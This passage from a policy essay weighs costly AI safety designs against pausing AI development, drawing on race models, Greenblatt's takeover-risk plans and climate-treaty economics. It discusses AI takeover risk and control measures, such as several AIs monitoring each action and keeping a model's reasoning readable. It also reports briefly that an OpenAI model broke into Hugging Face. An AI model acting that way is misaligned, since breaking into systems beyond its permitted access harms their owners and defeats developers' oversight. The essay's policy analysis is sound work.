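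Some failures will still appear only in more capable systems, and Bostrom's safety windfall supports Belrose on this point. But this is a reason to pause late, or to allow careful progress during the pause, rather than to avoid pausing. Costly designs give researchers a safer way to build the next system they need to study. A laboratory could train it slowly, keep its reasoning readable and have several other AIs monitor it, even if no company could sell a product made that way. A strict halt with no approvals would rule this out, and Belrose's objection remains strong against that kind of pause.

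### Whether the pause would ever be lifted

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) warned in 2023 that a pause might become indefinite. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. People tend to give immediate dangers much more weight than distant ones, so on each launch date they may prefer to wait a little longer. Officials who are neither old nor ill might always benefit personally from waiting a few decades, and their successors would be in the same position. Competition normally prevents such delays, but a single international body with wide discretion would have no competitors.

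A pause is easier to prolong when the conditions for ending it are vague. Officials who must wait until AI is "safe" can always ask for one more study, but if they have a particular design and a list of tests, they have to say which test the design failed. Bostrom thinks rules that allow development once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but doubts that anyone could specify the standards precisely enough. Research into costly designs is one way to find out what those standards should contain. It can't make officials act on them, and a frightened public might reject a design that passed every test.

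Carlsmith worries more that pauses will end too soon, but mentions expiry dates as one protection against institutions that entrench themselves. An expiry date would directly address Barnett's worry, but the restrictions would also end on that date even if no one had anything safe to build.

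## Partial coordination: what a lead or a national rule can pay for

Costly safety designs can come into use without strong coordination, contrary to the critics' first premise. A company that is a few months ahead can give up some of its lead to be more cautious, and one government can require all its companies to use a costly design. Neither could stop AI development around the world, so a pause would not be an alternative to the designs they adopt.

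### Greenblatt's ladder

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), ranks five situations by how much political will exists to prevent an AI takeover and how much time that allows for safety work. Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely and researchers get about ten years. Under Plan B, the American government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work and then hands that work over to its AIs, perhaps in a "janky" way. Under Plan D, a small team inside a mostly unwilling company does what it can with limited computing power. Under Plan E, almost nobody is trying, and the main task is to create political will. *AI 2040* uses the same letters for similar situations, with different numbers.

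Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which involves a strong international agreement, and 75% under Plan E. According to *the current bottleneck is political will not research*, his estimate is about 45% for Plan D, which is roughly today's world with perhaps ten people in each company working on safety measures. On these figures, the handful of determined people in Plan D lower the risk by 30 percentage points compared with Plan E, almost as much as the further 38 points gained by moving to Plan A. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, safety work can reduce the risk substantially without an agreement.

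### Three months late, or a tenth of the work

Some safe designs delay a system once, while others make it less efficient for as long as people use it. Suppose Harbour, the hypothetical developer, is six months ahead of its rival and has two safe designs to choose from. The late design takes three extra months because engineers check every training exercise first, but the finished system is as good as any other. The tenfold design is ready on time but does only a tenth as much work with the same computing power, because several other AIs check each action.

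With the late design, Harbour is still three months ahead. The tenfold design delays Harbour by more than its lead, because it needs ten times the computation to match an ordinary system. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, the estimate Carlsmith uses, Harbour takes about 27 months to reach today's frontier. If its computing power also doubles every six months, as Gan (2026) assumes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, it takes about 11 months.

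But Harbour can use each month of its lead only once. If every new model needs another three months of checking, Harbour uses up its lead on the second model and falls behind on the third.

Harbour could also limit the tenfold design to its most dangerous work, such as changes to the code that trains its next model. If that work is 5% of the total, Harbour needs 45% more computing power, which sets it back two to four months at the same rates. If it is 2%, the setback is one to two months.

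| Plan | Time for safety work | Late design | Tenfold design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Affordable for every model | Affordable |
| B | 1–3 years | Affordable for four models or more | Affordable only with a long lead |
| C | 2–9 months | Affordable for three models at most, and for none if the lead is two months | Only for the riskiest few per cent of the work |
| D | Hardly any | Out of reach | Only in small experiments |
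| E | None | Out of reach | Out of reach |

So a design that delays development by a few months can be useful two levels of coordination below an international agreement, but one that cuts performance by 90% across the board needs Plan A or the upper part of Plan B.

### Spending a lead

Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when the front-runner slows down for safety while it is ahead and speeds up before anyone overtakes it. This requires no agreement, no inspectors and no powerful new enforcement body.

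The drawback of relying on a lead is that a company must race to get one. If every company speeds up to gain time for later, they may all reach the dangerous stage sooner, with leads no longer than before. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the front-runner's lead is probably in the lower half of Plan C's range. A company could stay careful after its lead ran out, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It could then keep publishing safety research for others to use, but the companies still racing would continue to create the risk.

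*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes a way for one company's caution to spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, Amodei writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Better staff would then make up for part of the burden on Anthropic, and its rivals would start to bear some of the burden too. This account comes from the head of the company that benefits. The mechanism probably also works best for practices that demand little, since a rival has no reason to give up months of progress if a smaller step would satisfy recruits.

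### How rivals respond

A lead gives a developer more time if its rivals slow down too. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how rivals react to each other in an online game. Volunteers played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

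The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe about 58% of the time after the first round. The average was 64% in the group with the lowest risk and 56% in each of the other two. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

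The interesting patterns come from unplanned analyses. The strongest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which is the result in the paper's title, but this finding is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but that effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

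The players in the experiment played for £2, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars may behave differently. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. If the main pattern does carry over, a leader that visibly slows down might persuade some rivals to do the same, and rivals will probably copy a leader that cuts corners.

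Gan, an economist, estimates how much one company's restraint would achieve in a mathematical model. Three companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. Companies keep racing until the benefit of one more month of delay reaches a threshold:

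$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

$V$ is the reduction in the total hazard (roughly, the monthly chances of catastrophe added up) that another month would bring. $N$ is the number of companies, and $r$ is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three companies, $r$ at 0.25%, $\kappa$ at 7.5% and $\pi$ at one half, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If the companies decided together, the threshold would be only $r$, or 0.25%. One of them would win the prize at any common speed, and they would count the whole hazard instead of a third each.

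| Arrangement in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 50% | 75% |
| One company almost stops | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All must spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, with no speed limit | 75% | 54% |
| Common speed limit that delays AI by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common speed limit with no deadline | 0.06% | 6% |

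When one company almost stops, the others slow down somewhat, because each already has a better chance of winning and gains less from extra speed. The first company's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that a rule holding every company to that speed would. That is a poor result for a company that gives up the race, but a reduction of 18 points is still large.

The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of the real industry. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities. When Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the threshold for racing companies fell from 8.3% to 1.7%, still about seven times the threshold for companies that decide together.

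### What a national law can reach

A government can impose one rule on every company in the country, so Harbour would lose no customers to a cheaper domestic rival. In Gan's model, even a rule that requires five times as much safety work without limiting speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, although the companies respond by racing harder. The model probably exaggerates this response, because its companies earn no revenue from customers in the meantime and so spend all their remaining computing power on capabilities.

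Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of AI development. Gan concludes that it could reduce risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race.

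Foreign companies are harder to regulate. A law can keep their products out of the home market, but it can't stop them from training and using models abroad. Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international coordination because there is no international equivalent of a national government.

A company can use only its lead over its nearest rival to absorb the delay from a safer design, but a country whose law binds all its companies can use its lead over other countries. Amodei writes, in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size would be two to four times the delay from the late design, but would barely cover the tenfold design, which adds at least 11 months. That lead matches Gan's one-year speed limit only at its upper end, and Gan's model leaves out foreign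 rivals.

To reach Plan B, the government would have to lengthen the lead, for example by keeping advanced chips and stolen models away from Chinese companies. Amodei's plan combines a domestic slowdown with export controls and an attempt to coordinate with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland doubts that this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland takes Amodei's essay to imply that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe.

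Foreign competition may also be less fierce than a prisoner's dilemma suggests. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Rushing is the better choice if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is going slowly, it adds 40 points of risk, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. A national slowdown would then partly signal that cooperation is possible. The argument fails if the other government doesn't believe in the danger, and Carlsmith accepts that some governments may not.

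### What companies have paid so far

Companies have so far given up little time. In the clearest case, Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to Rojas, Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay.

Lifland reports a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers could keep improving their methods with existing models, and would presumably have better methods when training began. The estimate covers only the training delay, not any effect of moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work.

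Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable AI for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law requiring all American companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Two groups have estimated the effects.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | |
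| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for AI that matches the best human AI researchers; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The 14-day figures assume that the company keeps to the rule throughout the period of fastest progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that a wait causes little delay because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They add that these measures would not gain the year or two Amodei had earlier spoken of. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's policy to driving towards a hidden cliff at 85 kilometres an hour instead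 of 90. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Other companies have slowed down only under pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause model training because one of its models broke into Hugging Face, Axios reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed earlier temporary changes of pace at Anthropic but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

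Delays of days or weeks are too short for the more demanding safety work. Greenblatt has argued that if powerful AI arrives soon, companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which would have to show that the chance of catastrophe is very low. Anthropic's loosening of its own safety policy also suggests this. A company under Plan C or D can reduce the risk without being able to show that it is low, so a costly design meant for those plans has to be useful even when nobody can prove that it works.

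### How much room there is below a halt

A safety design matters in its own right if the world would accept the setback it causes but could not halt AI development instead. The evidence suggests that designs causing a delay of up to about a year can meet this condition. Without any rule, a company can accept a delay as long as its lead, which is rarely more than a few months, though companies have so far accepted only days or weeks. A national law could impose the same delay on every domestic company, which would let them use the country's longer lead over foreign rivals. If a design caused a delay of more than a year, or gave up most of its performance in all uses, the country would fall behind unless its foreign rivals accepted the same setback. The critics' objection is much stronger for these designs.

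Nobody has yet tested the upper part of this range. The 60- to 90-day wait is only a proposal, and the evidence that a government would go as far as a year consists of essays and models. If American politicians rejected every rule that caused more than a few weeks of delay, and companies kept giving up as little for safety as they have so far, the range would stay narrow until an alarming event changed their minds.

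Still, some influential people already prefer something between racing and pausing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes a speed limit on AI research and a government power to block dangerous training. Governments that share this view would accept a costly design but refuse to pause.

Critics could correctly reply that a government with the power to block training could also order all its companies to stop. But a halt in one country uses up the country's lead just as a slow design does, because foreign companies keep going. If the United States were nine months ahead and stopped for nine months, it would lose its lead and gain only what its safety researchers had learned in that time. If it instead spent three months on the late design, it would have a safer system and still be six months ahead. The critics' third premise requires a national halt to be as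 safe as a national design mandate, and it is not clear that it would be. Lifland would still start with a halt, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as the country could without losing to China, and a costly design would be one way to use that time.

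## Whether research into costly designs makes agreement more likely

What a government will accept short of a halt may depend on what researchers can offer it. Research can make a design less costly, and governments may accept a higher cost once they know exactly what they would be agreeing to. The critics instead treat the tolerated cost, the largest safety cost a world will bear, as fixed, and ask whether a given design costs less than that. But research could do harm if it persuades people that a pause is unnecessary, or if companies use the extra safety to go faster.

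### Something definite to require

An inspector can't enforce the instruction "make your AI safe". A rule that every consequential action must pass through an approved type of checker is much closer to something an inspector can enforce, but only if somebody has built the checker and a test for it.

The economist Scott Barrett made a similar point about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that limited each rich country's total emissions and largely left the means open. In *A Portfolio System of Climate Treaties*, Barrett (2008) argues that other countries could hardly enforce such limits through trade penalties, because officials would have to estimate the emissions from making each import. Those emissions can differ greatly even between identical products from the same country. He expects trade penalties to work better in some agreements that cover a single industry or gas.

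According to *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, succeeded partly because members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Similarly, shipowners complied far better with the rule to install separate ballast tanks than with limits on oil discharges. A government could likewise bar AI services that lack an approved checker from its market.

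Regulators might not need a finished design, though. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who sets how much computing power a company must spend on safety research before anyone knows how well that research will work. Committing early does little harm in the model, unless safety work also speeds up capability research. In the main case, the company diverts computing power from serving customers and spends much of it on safety early. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the dangerous period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

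But officials would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which Gan says is hard. With a finished design, they would only have to check that the company uses it.

### How much the size of the tax matters

Around 2021, two AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes and Koen Holtman, argued on a forum about whether a safety design is easier to enforce if it sacrifices little. Byrnes had written that every safety method has something like a dial that a developer can turn towards "more safe but less capable" or the other way. For example, a company can turn it towards safety by testing its system for longer before release, requiring human approval more often, or giving the system less money and internet access. Byrnes thought people should stop rejecting proposals for having such a dial and ask how much the safe setting sacrifices.

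He would reject a proposal only if no amount of extra time or money could make the safe AI match the unsafe one, and the safe AI was also too weak to help with advanced safety research. For every other proposal, the lower the tax the better. He hoped that a low tax, developers' own wish to keep control of their systems, and some form of coordination that he left for others to invent would persuade everyone to choose the safe setting.

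Holtman disagreed that a lower cost is always better. He argued that people who design laws and treaties want a dial they can force selfish companies to use, so the most useful dial is the one outsiders can check most easily. He considered the cost to the companies secondary, because they will complain about any rule. He also thought that calling the cost a tax invites opposition, and preferred to speak of enforcement.

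Byrnes accepted the point about checking and added it to his post, but replied that more people will pay a 0.1% tax than an 80% tax under the same enforcement. To avoid a rule, a company has to hire lawyers, risk fines or move somewhere lawless, and it will do so only if following the rule costs more. Holtman agreed that heavy enforcement drives people to escape it, and concluded that he and Byrnes did not fundamentally disagree.

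A simple calculation supports both. Suppose the worst penalty a government can impose is to take everything a company earns from a system. A company that cares only about money then obeys if its chance of being caught is greater than the share of earnings that the safe design costs. If the design costs 0.1% of earnings, a chance just over one in 1,000 is enough. If it costs 80%, the government has to catch more than four cheats in five. Cheaper designs lower the chance of detection needed, and designs that are easier to check make inspectors more likely to catch cheats.

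The same calculation weakens the claim that a halt is easier to enforce. An inspector can recognise a forbidden training run more easily than a forbidden design, but a company that obeys a halt gives up everything the new system would earn. With this penalty, only near-certain detection would deter a company from breaking the halt.

### What climate treaties suggest

Economists who study climate treaties have asked whether more countries join when a clean technology becomes cheaper. The answer depends on whether each country's cost falls as others adopt the technology.

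In *Getting to Zero*, a 2022 presentation by Barrett, the cost of switching to a clean technology does fall as more countries switch. A small version of his game, with invented numbers, has ten countries that all use a dirty technology. Each country that switches to a clean one gives every country, including itself, a benefit of $1 billion. A country that switches alone pays $3 billion, but its cost falls by $0.2 billion for each other country that switches, because suppliers gain experience. A country deciding on its own therefore switches only when its cost falls below $1 billion.

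| Cost of switching alone | Cost once the nine others have switched | Others who must switch before it pays to follow | Largest treaty that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.0 billion | $1.2 billion | It never pays | 3 countries |
| $2.9 billion | $1.1 billion | It never pays | 3 countries |
| $2.5 billion | $0.7 billion | 8 | 10 countries |
| $1.9 billion | $0.1 billion | 5 | 10 countries |

If the design's starting cost is $3 billion, three countries can make a treaty in which each gains $3 billion and pays $2.6 billion. If one left, the other two would abandon the treaty. A fourth country does better by staying out, because it gets the benefits without paying. Research that reduces the starting cost to $2.9 billion changes none of this. At $2.5 billion, all ten countries can join, because a country that left would see the others switch and find it worthwhile to follow them. Further research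 reduces the number of other countries that must switch before it is worthwhile for a country to follow.

But the three-country treaty also remains possible at $2.5 billion, and a country that switches when only three others have switched pays $1.9 billion for a benefit of $1 billion. Narita and Wagner show in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* that the feature sustaining full cooperation also makes it harder to reach, because countries are less certain what others will do.

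A costly AI design resembles this game in one respect, because a company loses less by using it when its rivals use it too. Harbour, the hypothetical company with the checked assistant, loses customers only while its rival sells an unchecked one. The resemblance fails for hidden projects, which gain more by cheating the more everyone else slows down.

Cheaper technology can also shrink a treaty. In *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, Barrett (2010) imagines 100 countries that can each remove ten units of carbon from the air. Each unit removed is worth 1 to every country and costs the country that removes it 79.5, however many others take part. In a treaty of 80 countries, each member gains 800 and pays 795. If one left, the remaining 79 would gain only 790 each and would stop removing carbon, so the treaty holds. The 20 countries outside it each gain 800 and pay nothing.

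If research cuts the cost to 19.5, a treaty of 20 countries is enough to make removal worthwhile, and the other 80 stay out. Total removal falls from 800 units to 200. The combined gain of all 100 countries falls slightly, from 16,400 to 16,100, although full participation would now be worth 80,500 instead of 20,500. The larger treaty held together at the higher cost because removal would have stopped being worthwhile for the remaining members if any one had left.

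This effect occurs only when many countries are involved. Suppose only two countries matter, and each one's adoption of a technology is worth 1 to each of them. If the technology costs 2.5, neither adopts it. At 1.5 they adopt it together by treaty, and at 0.8 each adopts it without one. Cheaper technology can only help here, because no smaller group could make a treaty and leave the others out. An AI agreement that depended mainly on the United States and China would be closer to this case, though a third country could still take advantage of it by hosting companies that fled the rule.

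Research may even make a treaty unnecessary. In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett concluded that treaties about new technology generally do no better than treaties about emissions, unless costs fall as more countries adopt the technology. But he treated the cost of adoption as fixed. *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) assumes that spending on research can reduce that cost.

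In their model, each of $N$ countries gains 1 whenever any country adopts the technology, so a country adopts it alone once the cost falls to 1. Countries may pay for the necessary research without any treaty if it costs no more than

$$N(N-1).$$

With ten countries and a benefit of $1 billion, the limit is $90 billion, or $9 billion each. Each country then gains $10 billion and pays $1 billion to adopt, which leaves $9 billion to cover its share of the research. It has a reason to pay, because without its share the research would be underfunded and nobody would adopt. A large coalition can also form and improve on this result. If the research costs more than $90 billion, the only stable coalition achieves very little. Even below the limit, it is possible that nobody pays because nobody else does.

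This has partly happened with solar power. Barrett cites an estimate that research accounted for 59% of the fall in the cost of solar panels and economies of scale for 22%. A government that wants cheap electricity may now choose solar without caring about the climate. The same could happen with some safe AI designs, especially checkers that also catch ordinary mistakes. It probably can't happen with tool AI, because a customer who wants unsupervised work will always prefer a system that can do it.

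### When a promising design weakens support for a pause

Many people support a halt because they think nobody knows how to build advanced AI safely. A design that seems to work weakens that argument, even if it later fails. There seems to be little direct evidence of how large this effect is.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the tolerated cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A design costs 30, and a halt becomes possible at 40. Research reduces the design's cost to 20, but publicity about it makes voters less willing to stop, so a halt now needs a tolerated cost of 50.

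| What the world can do | Chance before the research | Chance after the research |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the design nor a halt | 30% | 20% |
| The design but not a halt | 10% | 30% |
| A halt | 60% | 50% |

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% if the world neither halts nor adopts a costly design, and 10% if it halts. The research reduces the overall risk only if the design's risk is below 25%. If the design's risk is 10%, the research lowers the overall risk from 19% to 16%. If it is 35%, the research raises the overall risk from 21.5% to 23.5%. So the research does harm when it produces designs that look good enough to replace a halt but aren't much safer than ordinary AI.

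Research can also strengthen the case for waiting. In a forum discussion about whether coordination on AI gets easier with time, one participant argued that the clearer and easier to solve a problem becomes, the more willing people will be to wait for researchers to solve it. A design that has passed nine tests and failed one gives a government a specific reason to wait. Researchers are less likely to undermine a pause if they publish the failed test along with the successes than if they announce a breakthrough.

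### Safety spent on speed

Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and AI companies with better safety methods may do something similar. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, provide a model of that choice. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning the race, and safety. If $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts it spends on each, then

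$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $p$ is the performance of the company's AI and $s$ is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so $s = 9$ means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well each scales with computing power. The number $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. The winner gets a prize, and a disaster at any company harms all of them.

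Better safety methods raise $A$. The table below shows the model's results for two identical companies when $A$ doubles from 10 to 20. The results assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are one half, $B$ is 1, a disaster costs each company as much as the prize is worth, and a unit of computing power costs a tenth of the prize.

| | Weak conflict between speed and safety ($\theta$ = 0.5) | Strong conflict ($\theta$ = 2) |
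|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster before the improvement | 20% | 11% |
| After it, if companies spent as before | 11% | 6% |
| After it, once companies adjust their spending | 13% | 9% |
| If companies believe in the improvement but it isn't real | 24% | 16% |

With a weak conflict, the companies respond by using 29% less computing power for safety and 25% more for performance, which cancels a little over a quarter of the improvement. With a strong conflict, their response cancels about three fifths. The initial risk is lower in the strong-conflict column because the companies choose to go more slowly when speed is so dangerous. Better safety methods still reduce the risk in both cases, but a method that only seems to work increases it.

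Jensen and colleagues found that when companies are alike, a higher price for computing power makes disaster less likely if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. Cheaper computing power lets companies do more work on both safety and performance. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are one half, and a company with nine-to-one odds of avoiding disaster uses four times as much computing power for each. When $\theta$ is 2, its odds halve, and its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90% to 82%. When $\theta$ is 0.5, that chance rises to 93%. Research that makes safety scale better with computing power raises $\alpha$, and could make cheaper computing power lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it.

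Helping one careful company is not reliably safe either. A large enough discount on computing power lets it win easily and spend freely on safety, but a modest one can make its rivals cut corners to catch up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many settings but did not prove them. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, Jensen writes that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit are probably much better than simple price changes. Such discounts reward safety directly, but they too depend on research into what a safe system looks like, because auditors need something specific to check.

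### When rivals would slow down by themselves

Faster safety research might lead rivals to slow down without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to one. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between zero and one. While the more advanced company's AI is above the threshold, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and the risk may grow with the distance above the threshold. Each company earns more as its own AI improves, at a rate $\alpha$, and less as its rival's improves, at a rate $\beta$. These letters had different meanings in the previous model.

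In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a company that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader may go some distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level, they wait for the threshold if they are moderately above it, and then advance at the same speed as it. If they are so far above it that waiting isn't worthwhile, they race. The leader is willing to lose its lead because a rival that has caught up also has a reason to hold back. Pacing can't happen if the research field is too far behind, because the leader then never stops.

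Alternatively, both companies may race all the time. The risk determines which behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by departing from it alone. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of disaster above the threshold, assumed constant for simplicity.

- If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and the companies can't keep pacing.
- If $\lambda$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
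- If $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, the limits are $1-g$ and $2(1-g)$.

| Speed of safety progress ($g$) | Risk above the threshold ($\lambda$) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | Pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Pacing |

The first two rows show how research can backfire. If it cuts the risk of running ahead from 1.2 to 0.4, companies that would have stayed at the threshold, where there is no risk, race past it. In the last two rows, the threshold itself rises faster, so companies that pace give up less growth and pacing becomes more attractive. In this model, research into how to build the next system safely therefore helps more than research that only makes running ahead less dangerous.

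But fast safety progress doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. If the risk starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, a company that races against a fast-moving threshold stays only slightly above it, so it runs little risk and has little reason to slow down. With the profit and discount rates that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, racing remains an equilibrium at any speed of safety progress if the risk rises by 4 or less per unit of distance. If the risk rises by more than 2 per unit, pacing also becomes an equilibrium once safety progress is fast enough.

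Between those two values, both companies would prefer to pace, but each may race because it expects the other to. In one of their examples, with the threshold moving at half speed, a small leader that slows down against a rival that never does loses about 1.5% of its expected profits, which is still enough to make it race. Research can reduce what a company loses by pacing, but the company may still need an agreement, or some other reason to trust its rival, before it will pace.

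The model leaves out a good deal. Companies choose how fast to go but not which design to build, and they can't pay to speed up safety progress, which comes from outside.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If each company sees its rival's progress six months late, one that secretly races gains a lead of $(1-g)$ times six months of full-speed development before the other can respond. That lead is three months if the threshold moves at half speed, but only about 18 days if it moves at nine tenths of full speed, so faster safety progress also reduces the reward for cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators see models before release.

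## What this implies for research into costly methods

A funder deciding whether to pay for research into a costly safety design has to add up the design's value under partial coordination, after a pause, and in making agreement easier to reach. The funder can then compare the total with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

### Adding up the value

Divide the possible futures into worlds according to how far rivals coordinate. For each world $w$, let $P_w$ be its probability, $A_w$ the chance that developers there adopt the design, and $R_w$ the amount by which adoption lowers the chance of catastrophe, beyond what would happen anyway. Let $S$ be the value of any change the research makes to the probabilities of the worlds. The marginal value of the research is then

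$$V = \sum_w P_w A_w R_w + S.$$

In a world that would pause, "what would happen anyway" includes the pause, so the design counts only for what it adds.

The numbers in this example are imaginary.

| World | Probability | Chance of adoption | Cut in risk if adopted | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 0.70 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| Partial coordination | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.0080 |
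| Strong coordination | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.0056 |

The chance of catastrophe is 0.30 with no coordination. With strong coordination, governments pause and the risk falls to 0.15, which remains because something may go wrong after the pause ends. Using the costly design at that point would lower the risk by another 0.07. This happens in four cases out of five, so the average risk with strong coordination is 0.094.

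If the research also moves one percentage point of probability from no coordination to strong coordination, it lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by another 0.01 × (0.30 − 0.094), or about 0.0021. The total reduction is about 0.0157, or 1.6 percentage points.

A cheap method with the same development cost might cut the risk by only 0.02, but it could do so in every world. If developers adopted it half the time, its value would be 0.01. On these numbers, the costly design is the better investment.

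That ranking depends heavily on how often partially coordinated developers adopt the costly design. If they adopt it 10% of the time instead of 40%, its total falls to about 0.0097 and the cheap method is slightly better. The two are equal at an adoption rate of about 12%.

The critics' premises imply that adoption under partial coordination, the further cut in risk after a pause, and $S$ are all zero, so the total is zero. But to persuade a funder, critics only need the total to be lower than the value of the alternatives, which in this example happens once adoption under partial coordination falls below 12%.

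### How likely each world is

According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A's writers give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy, puts the range at 3–15%. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". The next table applies these odds to the imaginary design and offsets any change in the odds of strong coordination with an equal and opposite change in the odds of no coordination.

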